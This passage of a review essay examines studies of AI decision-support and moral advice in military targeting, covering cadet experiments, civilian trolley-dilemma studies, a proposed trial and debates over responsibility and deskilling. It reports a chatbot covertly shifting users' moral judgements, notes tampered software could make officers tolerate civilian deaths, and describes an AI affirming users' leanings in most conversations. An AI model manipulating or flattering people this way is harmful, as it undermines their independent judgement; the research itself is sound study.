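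Tossell and colleagues call the cadets' return to their earlier answers a "moral rebound", in which the cadets reasserted their own values. The design cannot establish this, because the advice to protect civilians always came last. A cadet who went back to option 2 may have been reasserting a conviction or simply following the latest recommendation. Giving half the cadets the recommendations in reverse order would have helped separate these explanations.

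The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, so nobody knows how many cadets would have changed their minds just because someone asked again. The choice was also hypothetical, so a cadet who picked option 5 didn't have to give an order or be held responsible for any deaths.

Open deference to the adviser never appeared in more than 8% of the cadets' written explanations. One cadet in the robot group wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and one in the other group wrote of the human adviser, "He's an idiot." But people do not always know what has influenced them, and half the cadets changed their answers.

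The first recommendation was option 5. If sacrificing civilians means attacking them, this option breaks the rule of distinction, however many soldiers it saves, and an adviser built on the laws of war would have to rule it out. The cadets moved towards it about as readily as they later moved away from it, so an adviser's ability to persuade is not evidence that its advice does any good.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

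In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy on two days in August and September 2024. Almost half had taken a university course in military ethics. Each played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres away, using a remote-controlled weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. According to the briefing, civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. The gunner could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

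Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and either clicked to shoot or let the clip finish. In one series of clips, a person in military or civilian clothes came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera and approached a colleague. In the other, a man or a woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a colleague.

Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels and the rest had none, which gave 12 combinations in each series. The labels imitated object-recognition software, which draws a box around a thing and names it. The researchers also varied the resolution of the footage. They counted a trainee's decision as correct if it complied with the laws of war and the order on opening fire. For example, it was correct to shoot someone aiming a rifle at friendly forces, but not someone holding a camera.

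The clips without labels provide the comparison that the American study lacked. The table gives the estimated effect of each feature on the chance of a correct decision. A positive number means the feature made a correct decision more likely. The standard error, in brackets, measures the uncertainty, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Feature | First series, higher resolution | First series, lower resolution | Second series, higher resolution | Second series, lower resolution |
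|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (starting value) | 0.84 (0.17) | −0.14 (0.21) | 2.98 (0.28) | 2.94 (0.44) |
| Camera or phone, not a weapon | −1.72 (0.18) | −1.67 (0.22) | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39) |
| Civilian clothing | −0.27 (0.15) | 0.02 (0.21) | Not varied | Not varied |
| Man, not woman | Not varied | Not varied | 0.55 (0.27) | 0.82 (0.34) |
| Correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
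| No label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

None of the eight label estimates is statistically significant. What the person held mattered far more, except in the second series at higher resolution.

These numbers are easier to understand as percentages. If the researchers used a logit model, the usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, the chance of a correct decision is

chance = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

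where x is the intercept plus or minus the effect of each feature. The model codes a rifle as −1 and a camera as 1. In the first series at higher resolution, x is therefore 0.84 + 1.72 = 2.56 for a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 = −0.88 for a camera. That gives a 93% chance of a correct decision when the person held a rifle and 29% when the person held a camera, averaged over clothing and labels. These percentages are the present author's calculation and do not appear in the published article.

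The second percentage is alarming because it means the trainees would have shot the person with the camera about 71% of the time, since the only alternative to a correct decision was to shoot. In the second series at the same resolution, by the equivalent calculation, about 94% of decisions were correct when the person held a phone. A camera raised to the eye may look more like an aimed rifle, and a person walking towards a colleague may seem more threatening than one walking past.

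The labels hardly changed this. The same calculation for the person with the camera gives 32% correct decisions without labels, 29% with correct labels and 27% with incorrect ones. But the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, which would still spare many photographers. The true figure with correct labels could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%, allowing only for the uncertainty in the correct-label estimate.

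In the first series at lower resolution, trainees seem to have decided less accurately without labels. The estimate of this difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, the same ratio as for the clothing estimate that the article marks as significant. One such result out of eight is more likely to be due to chance. If the effect is real, even incorrect labels helped with blurred footage, perhaps because they made trainees look again.

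Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels partly because the researchers had told them the labels could be wrong, and partly because people trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. If the second reason is right, the trainees trusted their eyes even with the camera, where their eyes were least reliable and a correct label would have been most useful.

A label such as "Camera" is also not moral advice, because it gives only a fact, which the gunner must then connect with the order on opening fire. An adviser could make that connection by displaying "No hostile intent identified; your orders do not allow you to fire." The experiment did not test whether trainees would have heeded such a message.

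### Why both results can hold

The American cadets answered a question about values on which people reasonably disagree. After they read an explicit recommendation, the researchers asked them to decide again. The Australian trainees had to judge a visible fact within seconds, and nobody asked them to reconsider after they saw the label. It makes sense that people rely more on advice in the first situation and more on their eyes in the second.

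An experiment on civilians supports this explanation. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images, for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A robot randomly agreed or disagreed with their answer. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

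When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% online. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online. Automation bias can be very large when measured this way. But these participants could not check the robot's answer because the symbol had disappeared, while the Australian trainees could keep looking at the person on the screen.

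The robot had introduced itself as fallible, so a warning about errors is not enough to make people ignore a machine. People's confidence in their first answer was a better predictor of whether they changed it. In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after a disagreement had been about 66% confident in it, compared with 49% for those who reversed. An adviser may therefore have the least influence on a commander who is confident in a wrong decision.

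"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for what these participants did. If two people judge a yes-or-no question independently and disagree, the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right. The online participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, so it was reasonable for them to defer. They were wrong about its accuracy, but nobody had given them any figures on it. That is a good reason for an adviser to display its record, such as how many of its last hundred warnings proved correct.

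The online experiment also helps answer whether people find a human-sounding voice harder to dismiss than a line of text, a question Probasco and Jang left open. Participants reversed their identification in 69% of disagreements with a talking machine and in 65% with a similar machine that displayed its answer in a text box. The voice made a small difference.

Military training may reduce this deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and could change their answer.

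The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the tasks that came with a recommendation, compared with 23% for the public. The cadets also switched more often for a tested adviser (8.5%) than for one still being tested (4.6%), while the public switched about as often for both (11.7% and 11.4%). These figures come from the paper's comparison of the different recommendations, which uses a lower set of rates. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made little difference to either group.

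Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can identify the aircraft needs advice less. The researchers also surveyed the two groups three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and chatbots became familiar in between. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a course on AI would make other soldiers equally discerning.

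Kahn and colleagues also contradict French and Lindsay's account of the USS Vincennes, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected that identification. Because the accounts conflict, designers should not rely much on the case as an example of either obeying or ignoring a machine.

Another military study, *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, used a task closer to an adviser's real one. Cadets played drone operators working alongside AIs that differed in "moral behaviour". They decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), concludes that the AI's behaviour influenced the cadets' decisions. A system may therefore affect moral choices through its own behaviour as well as its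 advice.

### Moral advice to civilians

Researchers have studied AI moral advice far more often in civilians than in military personnel. Many of these civilian experiments use the "footbridge" dilemma, in which participants judge whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people.

The effect of advice on this question can be huge. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed the answers of 1,269 people who had read a recommendation either for or against pushing the stranger. The table shows how many thought it right to push:

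| Source of the advice | Reasons given? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

Neither the named source nor the reasons made a significant difference to whether users followed the advice. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people in a painful dilemma welcome any advice that offers a way out. A detailed justification may not make users more critical, since these users followed a bare instruction just as readily.

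In another experiment, people did conform more when an AI gave reasons. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, and in 12 of these the advice went against the usual moral view. One group heard a supposed AI state its answers, another heard it add a short philosophical reason, and a third heard six actors, posing as fellow participants, all give the same answer. On a scale where lower scores mean greater conformity, the averages were 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the actors.

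Repetition may explain the difference between the two experiments. A person can take one odd recommendation at face value, but a machine that gives a dozen odd answers in a row without explanation looks broken. A commander would also receive advice many times, so the Russian experiment is probably the better guide on this point. Its result supports including reasons with warnings, although here the reasons led people towards answers that most would reject.

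Confidence also matters when the advice concerns a moral question. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 people to judge two trolley dilemmas, then showed them an argument by ChatGPT against their judgement. In the footbridge case, 37% reversed their judgement, and 32% did so in a version where a person diverts the trolley with a switch. People who had been less sure or had found the question harder were more likely to reverse, but general trust in AI did not predict reversal. A questionnaire about officers' attitudes to AI would therefore be a poor substitute for observing whether they heed its advice.

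The kind of advice may also matter. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that advice to follow a moral rule reliably changed people's choices across nine dilemmas, while advice to do whatever produced the best overall result had little effect. AI and human advice had similar influence. These results are encouraging for an adviser that mainly reminds people of prohibitions, but the American cadets were swayed when their adviser recommended minimising total deaths.

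Most of these experiments measure a judgement minutes after the advice. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked for an effect two weeks later. Their 53 participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot.

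| Purpose of the chatbot | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgement stricter | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Make the judgement more lenient | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which suggests they had not noticed the attempt to influence them. An army, or an enemy that tampered with the army's software, might use the same method to make officers gradually more tolerant of civilian deaths.

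The chatbot may not have caused all of the change in people's ratings. It nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate the same thing twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. But the neutral conversations are a weak check on it, because the ratings in them started near the middle and had little room to move closer.

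### When the decision costs something

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied a decision involving real money instead of an imaginary trolley problem. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice in a live chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and the rest chose without discussing it. The final sample, including the human advisers, was 572 people.

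Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences are not statistically significant. Trust in an adviser is different from influence over a decision, so a designer who measured only trust would have judged the AI successful.

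The advice may have failed to change donations because it contained so little disagreement. The AI affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both hardly ever challenged the person openly. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it named a sum, it recommended an average of £36.70.

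A machine adviser might reject every unlawful plan in a written exam but still approve one when a commander argues for it. Maier and colleagues conclude that safety tests have to include live conversations with users. In a military test, some officers should argue hard for an attack that lawyers have already judged unlawful.

### An experiment on unlawful force

Of these studies, the Australian one comes closest to measuring unlawful force, but its labels contained no advice about the law. A better experiment would recruit officers who approve attacks and give them realistic target files. A panel of military lawyers would decide in advance which plans are unlawful, without seeing the adviser's output. The adviser would need to make realistic mistakes, both missing violations and raising false alarms.

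The researchers should assign the officers at random to three groups, one with no help, one with the adviser, and one with a printed card listing the same few questions to consider for every plan. The third group is needed to tell whether any benefit comes from the software's judgement or just from a pause to think. If the card worked equally well, an army could save a lot of money by using it instead of the software.

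The main result would be the share of unlawful plans that officers approve. In the group with the adviser, this share is determined by three numbers: the share of unlawful plans the adviser detects (d), the chance that an officer approves one despite a warning (w), and the chance that an officer approves one when no warning appears (s).

share of unlawful plans approved = dw + (1 − d)s

Suppose officers without help approve 30% of unlawful plans. With an adviser, they approve 15% of the unlawful plans it warns about but 50% of those it misses, because they take the lack of a warning to mean the plan is lawful. If the adviser detects 90% of violations, officers approve 18.5% of unlawful plans overall. If it detects only half, they approve 32.5%, which is worse than having no adviser, even though they heed its warnings just as often.

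Researchers who study automation bias call the mistakes behind the last term errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice. The experiments described above mostly measure whether people follow advice they receive, so they provide little evidence about errors of omission. The new experiment should also record how many lawful attacks officers call off, since an adviser could prevent every unlawful attack by deterring officers from attacking at all.

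Such an experiment would have to be larger than either of the two main military experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20%, researchers would need about 290 independent decisions on unlawful plans in each group. But one officer's decisions would not be independent, because an officer who is careless with one plan is likely to be careless with others. If each officer judged ten unlawful plans and the correlation between one officer's decisions were 0.2, the number of decisions needed would rise by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 810 per group. This would require a little over 80 officers per group, or about 245 across three groups.

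The proportion of unlawful plans is harder to choose. If it were a quarter, each officer would need to judge only 40 plans. But 75% of the warnings from an adviser as accurate as the one in the earlier false-alarm example would then be correct, compared with 16% in a force where only 2% of plans are unlawful. Officers in the experiment would therefore learn to trust an adviser that they might learn to ignore in service. Keeping the proportion at 2% would require each officer to judge 500 plans, which would take weeks, though a smaller group could do this to measure how quickly people stop reading the warnings.

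The decisions should also have consequences for the officers. An exercise could count towards their assessment and include a superior who demands results and a lawyer who reviews the decisions afterwards. Later, an army could introduce the adviser in its headquarters in random order and compare the headquarters that have it with those still waiting for it. That would measure its effect on real attacks, if investigators examined attacks equally thoroughly in both groups and did not know which headquarters had the adviser.

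## Responsibility and moral skill when a machine advises

When an attack goes wrong after a machine has assessed it, the fault may lie with the commander, with the officers who put the machine into service, or with the people who built it. Three invented cases show how much depends on what the machine advised:

1. An adviser finds nothing against a strike on a building listed as a barracks. The building is a school, and the strike kills children.
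2. The adviser correctly warns that the building is probably a school. The commander attacks anyway.
3. The adviser mistakes a house full of gunmen for a clinic and warns against attacking it. The commander calls off the strike, and the gunmen kill four soldiers.

According to Devitt (2022), a person is to blame for a harm only if they did something faulty that played a significant part in causing it. They may have intended the harm, foreseen it and done nothing (recklessness), or failed to consider it although it was probable (negligence). They must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide. People misinformed by others are not to blame unless they kept themselves uninformed.

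### Who answers in each case

The commander who ignored a correct warning is the easiest to judge. The commander was reckless if they read it and attacked without checking, and negligent if they dismissed it unread. It is a weak defence that most of the adviser's warnings had been wrong. Only 16% were right in the earlier false-alarm example, but a one-in-six chance that a building is a school is still a strong reason to look again before bombing it. But some of the responsibility passes to any senior officers who knew about the false alarms and did not fix them.

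When the machine wrongly reports no objection, the commander's responsibility depends largely on whether they could have checked. Hew (2017), in *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, argues that commanders can deserve praise or blame only if they understand what the symbols on their screens mean and can find out whether those symbols are true. Hew borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives cards with Chinese symbols, and uses an English rulebook to choose which cards to send back. His answers are correct, but he understands none of them. A commander who attacks whenever a light turns green is in much the same position. A commander who could have checked the facts and chose not to is responsible for not knowing them.

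Checking can also be possible but very hard. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes the display on the USS Vincennes, which did not show how fast the Iranian airliner was changing altitude. The crew had to calculate this during combat by comparing readings taken at different times. They believed the plane was descending towards them when it was climbing. It would be harsh to blame them as if they could have checked at a glance, and designers who make a vital fact hard to check share responsibility for the mistake.

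Under Devitt's conditions, the commander in the first case is not to blame if they had no way to check. Someone else may still be at fault, such as an official who knew about the school and left the database entry unchanged. But Hew knows of no established procedure for dividing responsibility among those who designed, approved and built a system.

The commander who held fire is the hardest to blame. Devitt mentions revised Pentagon guidance that told forces to presume civilian status until they had evidence of military status, and this commander acted in keeping with it. Blame would be fair if the commander had access to better information, for example from a patrol that had watched the gunmen enter the house. The developers share responsibility if they knew that the software often mistook houses for clinics and told nobody. In practice, this commander may face harder questions than the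 one who bombed the school, because armies usually investigate their own losses more thoroughly than foreign civilian deaths. Commanders would then learn that obeying a warning puts their careers at greater risk than ignoring it.

### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Andreas Matthias, the critic of the ethical governor, coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the problem to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow's example is an armed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has the facts right, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

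The argument starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow thinks armies owe this to their enemies as a minimal form of respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. Sparrow then considers who that could be:

- The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have openly told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
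- The commander accepted a risk by sending the weapon into battle, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target, and the more freely the weapon chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.
- The machine cannot be responsible because nobody could punish it. Punishment requires suffering that other people would recognise and take seriously, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be capable of it.

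Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do. An army that uses either must hold nobody responsible for some deaths or punish an officer for something the officer did not control. Sparrow accepts that war will always include some accidents for which nobody is responsible, but objects to weapons that make this the normal result.

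Arkin and colleagues agree that someone must be responsible and think it is feasible to determine who. Their responsibility advisor would make people accept responsibility explicitly at each step. They also argue that Sparrow overlooks robots governed by written rules. People can inspect such a robot's rules and beliefs, so responsibility returns to those who designed, deployed and commanded it. In response to Matthias's point about learning machines, they would let the ethical components learn only in a form that people can read. The robot could acquire new rules only between missions, and the operator would see them before the next one. They admit that it would be "naïve" to expect the advisor to solve every problem, since even courts find it hard to assign responsibility for war crimes.

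This reply works well for the governor's list of rules, but less well for the opaque software that classifies its targets. Advisers built on language models are even further from the design that Arkin and colleagues defended.

### What a signature can and cannot do

Sparrow's critics have proposed two ways to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can determine who is responsible.

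Armed forces already hold people responsible for things they did not personally do. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Lukas Filler gives the example of a ship's captain who is asleep when the crew negligently causes a collision. The navy relieves the captain of command because the captain was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without supervision. A signature can create this kind of responsibility by identifying who must explain what happened and perhaps lose a post over it. But it can't make an unforeseeable error the signer's fault, so it would be a poor basis for a prison sentence.

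It is often possible to predict how frequently a machine will err without predicting each error. In the false-alarm example, 2 of the 884 decisions that drew no warning were unlawful. A general who adopts the adviser knowing that figure can fairly take responsibility for those two attacks, much as a gunner accepts that some shells will miss. But the figure holds only where conditions resemble those of the test. Filler describes software trained in cities that treats certain behaviour as hostile, although it is ordinary in the countryside. Someone who signs the acceptance form without knowing where the software was trained has not knowingly accepted that risk. The form should therefore state the measured error rates and the test conditions.

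It also matters who signs. In Arkin and colleagues' prototype, the operator types the final acceptance. But an operator has little influence over the software's errors and may be unable to refuse without disobeying an order. Devitt expects society to punish operators after an incident while those who create and maintain the systems escape punishment. Devitt calls such operators "cooked apples", meaning good people whom the military has put in an untenable position. The most important signature therefore belongs to someone senior enough to have kept the system out of service.

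### When a human makes the decision

Sparrow's argument is much weaker when the machine only advises, because a person always decides whether to attack. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but expects armies to stop requiring it as combat gets faster. A version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see only icons that software has sorted into friends and enemies. Sparrow doubts that the pilot can fairly be held responsible for shooting down a friendly aircraft that the software mislabelled. The commander who bombed the school is in a similar position if the screen was the only source of information.

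Filler denies that the technology creates any gap, and argues that one appears only when an institution allows it, deliberately or through neglect. On this view, trusting software without question is no different from ordering fire on an unverified report, and nobody thinks that such a report relieves the commander of responsibility.

The comparison is useful but leaves out accountability. If a scout reports a school as a barracks, the commander can question the scout, and the army can discipline a careless one. Software cannot be held accountable, so a person has to answer for its report. An army could use Filler's own division of responsibility, under which developers would answer for foreseeable flaws, operators for using the system sensibly, commanders for authorising its use, and states for the rules that govern it. It could also name one officer to answer for the accuracy of the adviser's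 data.

Filler also distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its result, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A log of warnings and overrides provides traceability and makes accountability easier. But someone still has to act on the log, and in October the findings on the Minab strike were still unpublished.

A commander can also be at fault for refusing to use an adviser. Filler argues that a commander who turns down a tool that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians accepts avoidable harm to feel morally safe. If an adviser had a good record of finding schools on target lists, a commander who switched it off would be accountable for strikes on any schools it would have found.

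### Moral distance and technical permission

A machine adviser may also change how responsible a commander feels. Cummings argues that screens and automated recommendations can create a "moral buffer", a psychological distance between people and the harm they do. People may treat the computer as another member of the group and pass some of their responsibility to it.

The supporting evidence is indirect. In Milgram's obedience experiments, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks when they could see the person supposedly receiving them, but only 35% refused when that person was out of sight. A commander in a distant headquarters is already out of sight of the victims, with or without an adviser, so these results do not show whether the advice adds to the commander's sense of distance. Physical distance is also an unreliable guide to emotional distance. Filler points out that drone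 operators who watch their targets for long periods in high definition may become painfully familiar with them and suffer lasting moral injury.

There is better evidence for a remedy. Cummings describes an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people flying a simulated aircraft had to justify their strategies and results. They made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. No lives were at stake in the simulation, but the finding supports asking a commander for a written reason rather than a tick or a typed name.

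Cummings also cites research on "social loafing", the tendency of people to feel less responsible for a task they share, and suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision. This is a problem for the two-person override, because each officer may rely on the other to have thought the decision through. The software should therefore require both officers to enter their own reason before they see the other's.

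Filler warns about leaders more than operators. Confidence scores, legal checks and validation steps can work as a "moral car wash", so that leaders feel the system authorised an attack rather than that they chose it. Senior officers can later claim they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down to the operators. Filler thinks even a justified killing should leave a moral burden on whoever ordered it, and that this burden restrains violence.

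Filler offers no measurements of this effect, but an adviser could plausibly have it. "No objection" sounds like permission, whereas "No prohibition found; nobody has confirmed the building's use since March; about six people may die" leaves the commander with a decision to make. Asking an officer to accept responsibility carries the same risk if it becomes routine, because an officer who has ticked every box may feel no need to think further about the ethics.

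### Whether judgement fades without practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised the worry about moral deskilling in 2015. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, sets out Vallor's argument and criticises it. The idea of deskilling comes from the sociologist Harry Braverman, who described how factories moved craftsmen's knowledge into machines and management, leaving workers with simpler tasks and less control. Vallor treats moral judgement as a skill too, learned through habit, good examples and chances to practise. Vallor thinks a classroom or simulator is not enough for soldiers, who acquire this skill only in war. On this view, if machines do more of the fighting, the people who supervise them will eventually lack the experience to correct them.

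Vallor was writing about automation that removes soldiers from the battlefield. A machine adviser leaves the commander in place but may take over noticing that something is wrong. An officer who waits for a warning about the school gets less practice in asking what the building is used for.

Hovd objects that Vallor treats military virtue as unlike any other kind. If people could learn it only in war, civilians would have no standing to judge an army's conduct, and most soldiers would see too little combat to learn it. Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who confronted the killers at My Lai. Thompson had been a Boy Scout, was active in a church, and grew up in a Georgia family that condemned racism, all of which may have prepared him to act as he did. But one case is not enough to establish where moral skill usually comes from. Hovd's argument is also about how people acquire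 the skill, whereas the danger from a machine adviser is that experienced officers lose it through disuse.

Hovd thinks the greater danger lies in institutions, and that leaders are therefore more likely than operators to lose their moral bearings. A new technology can make an officer less skilled by changing what the army can do, just as a rule change can make a basketball player less skilled even though the player's abilities stay the same. Drones made air attacks cheaper and safer for the attacker, so the United States could carry out many more of them. Its lawyers defended the strikes by arguing that the technology itself broke no law. Hovd objects that this left out the scale of the campaign and its effect on people who lived under constant surveillance from armed aircraft.

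This applies well to advisers. A headquarters that attacks hundreds of targets a day could pass each one through the software without anyone asking whether the whole campaign had become excessive. Hovd also sees little harm in knowledge moving from people to machines and procedures, as long as the institution as a whole keeps it. On that view, it matters little if an officer forgets the rule about hospitals, as long as the software contains it. But someone must still notice when the software is wrong.

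Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, defend the worry about individuals in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They rely on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. People acquire it by deliberating, just as they become brave by acting bravely. An officer who repeatedly defers to a machine forms a habit of deferring, so the officer's judgement can weaken even while decisions improve. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose the technology, and they think routinely ignoring a useful tool is imprudent. They want officers to learn to plan both with and without AI, partly because it may be unavailable in war.

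The formula for the proposed experiment gives a rough idea of what is at stake. In that invented example, officers approved 30% of unlawful plans without an adviser, and 50% of those that an adviser missed. Suppose that years of reliance raised the 50% to 80%:

| Share of violations the adviser detects | Unlawful plans approved at first | After deskilling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.5% | 21.5% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 47.5% |

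On these numbers, deskilling would remove about a quarter of the benefit of a good adviser and make a mediocre one far more harmful. The table leaves out days when the adviser is not working and counts only results. Ringquist and Thompson would add that officers' character matters in itself.

The size of this effect is still a conjecture. Cummings cites the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who contended that too much automation degrades the skills of the people who operate it. Moral judgement may fade in the same way, but neither Hovd nor Ringquist and Thompson measured whether it does. An army could test this by giving the adviser to half of a group of officers for a year, then taking it away and having everyone judge new plans unaided. Meanwhile, commanders could record their own view before seeing the machine's advice. That would take a minute or two in a planning cell and give officers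 some of the practice that the Socratic assistant was meant to provide.

### Whether a machine's moral advice deserves deference

In a later paper, *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues against deferring to a machine on moral questions, even if it gives the same answers as the experts. In the central example, a man called Adam must decide whether doctors should continue treating his father, who is in a coma. If they stop, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults a phone app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps well that night.

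Sparrow thinks Adam has behaved foolishly. Someone who relies on an app to calculate mortgage interest, or on a mechanic to diagnose a car, has done nothing wrong, because it does not matter who works out the answer. But a moral decision belongs to the person who has to make it. If Adam later thinks he chose wrongly, he will be the one who feels remorse, and the quality of the advice will not comfort him.

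People also judge moral advice partly by who gives it. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that a person's life can give weight to their words, for example when they have faced the same decision and lived with it. A machine has no such life, so nothing can distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow concedes that explaining a moral theory is useful whoever does it, and that a machine can advise in the way a book can.

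This concession covers much of what a commander's adviser offers. The law on hospitals, the age of an image, and the fact that no order requires the attack are more like information from a book than advice from a wise friend. Lawyers can test how often the adviser gets these right. Sparrow's argument applies much more strongly to advice on how many civilian deaths a target is worth, where experts disagree and the commander has to live with the answer.

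Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, questions how much the source matters even for moral advice. Sparrow had remarked that words that are profound from a moral exemplar are banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin replies that someone might think about a message on a tea towel and rightly decide to take it seriously. In Gogoshin's version of the story, the machine has observed Adam for a long time and knows his values better than anyone else does. Adam takes its advice knowing that he is still responsible, and doing so no longer seems foolish. Gogoshin adds that most moral failures come from weakness, selfishness, impulse or inattention, not from ignorance of what is right. A machine needs no moral authority to help with inattention, because it only has to mention the school before the commander decides.

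On this view, advice is good if its reasons are good, and the listener can judge those reasons without trusting the speaker. A commander can check "Last month's image shows a playground" by looking at the image. But to judge "The expected deaths would be excessive", the commander would also need to know what the software counted and how it weighed the result. People do not always examine reasons, even when they could. The American cadets moved towards sacrificing civilians after reading a recommendation that contained no new facts.

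A commander with only seconds to decide cannot examine the reasons for a machine's advice and has to rely on its track record. The same track record can justify holding fire when the machine warns against an attack but not firing when the machine clears one, because a commander who wrongly holds fire usually gets another chance, although soldiers under fire may not be able to wait.
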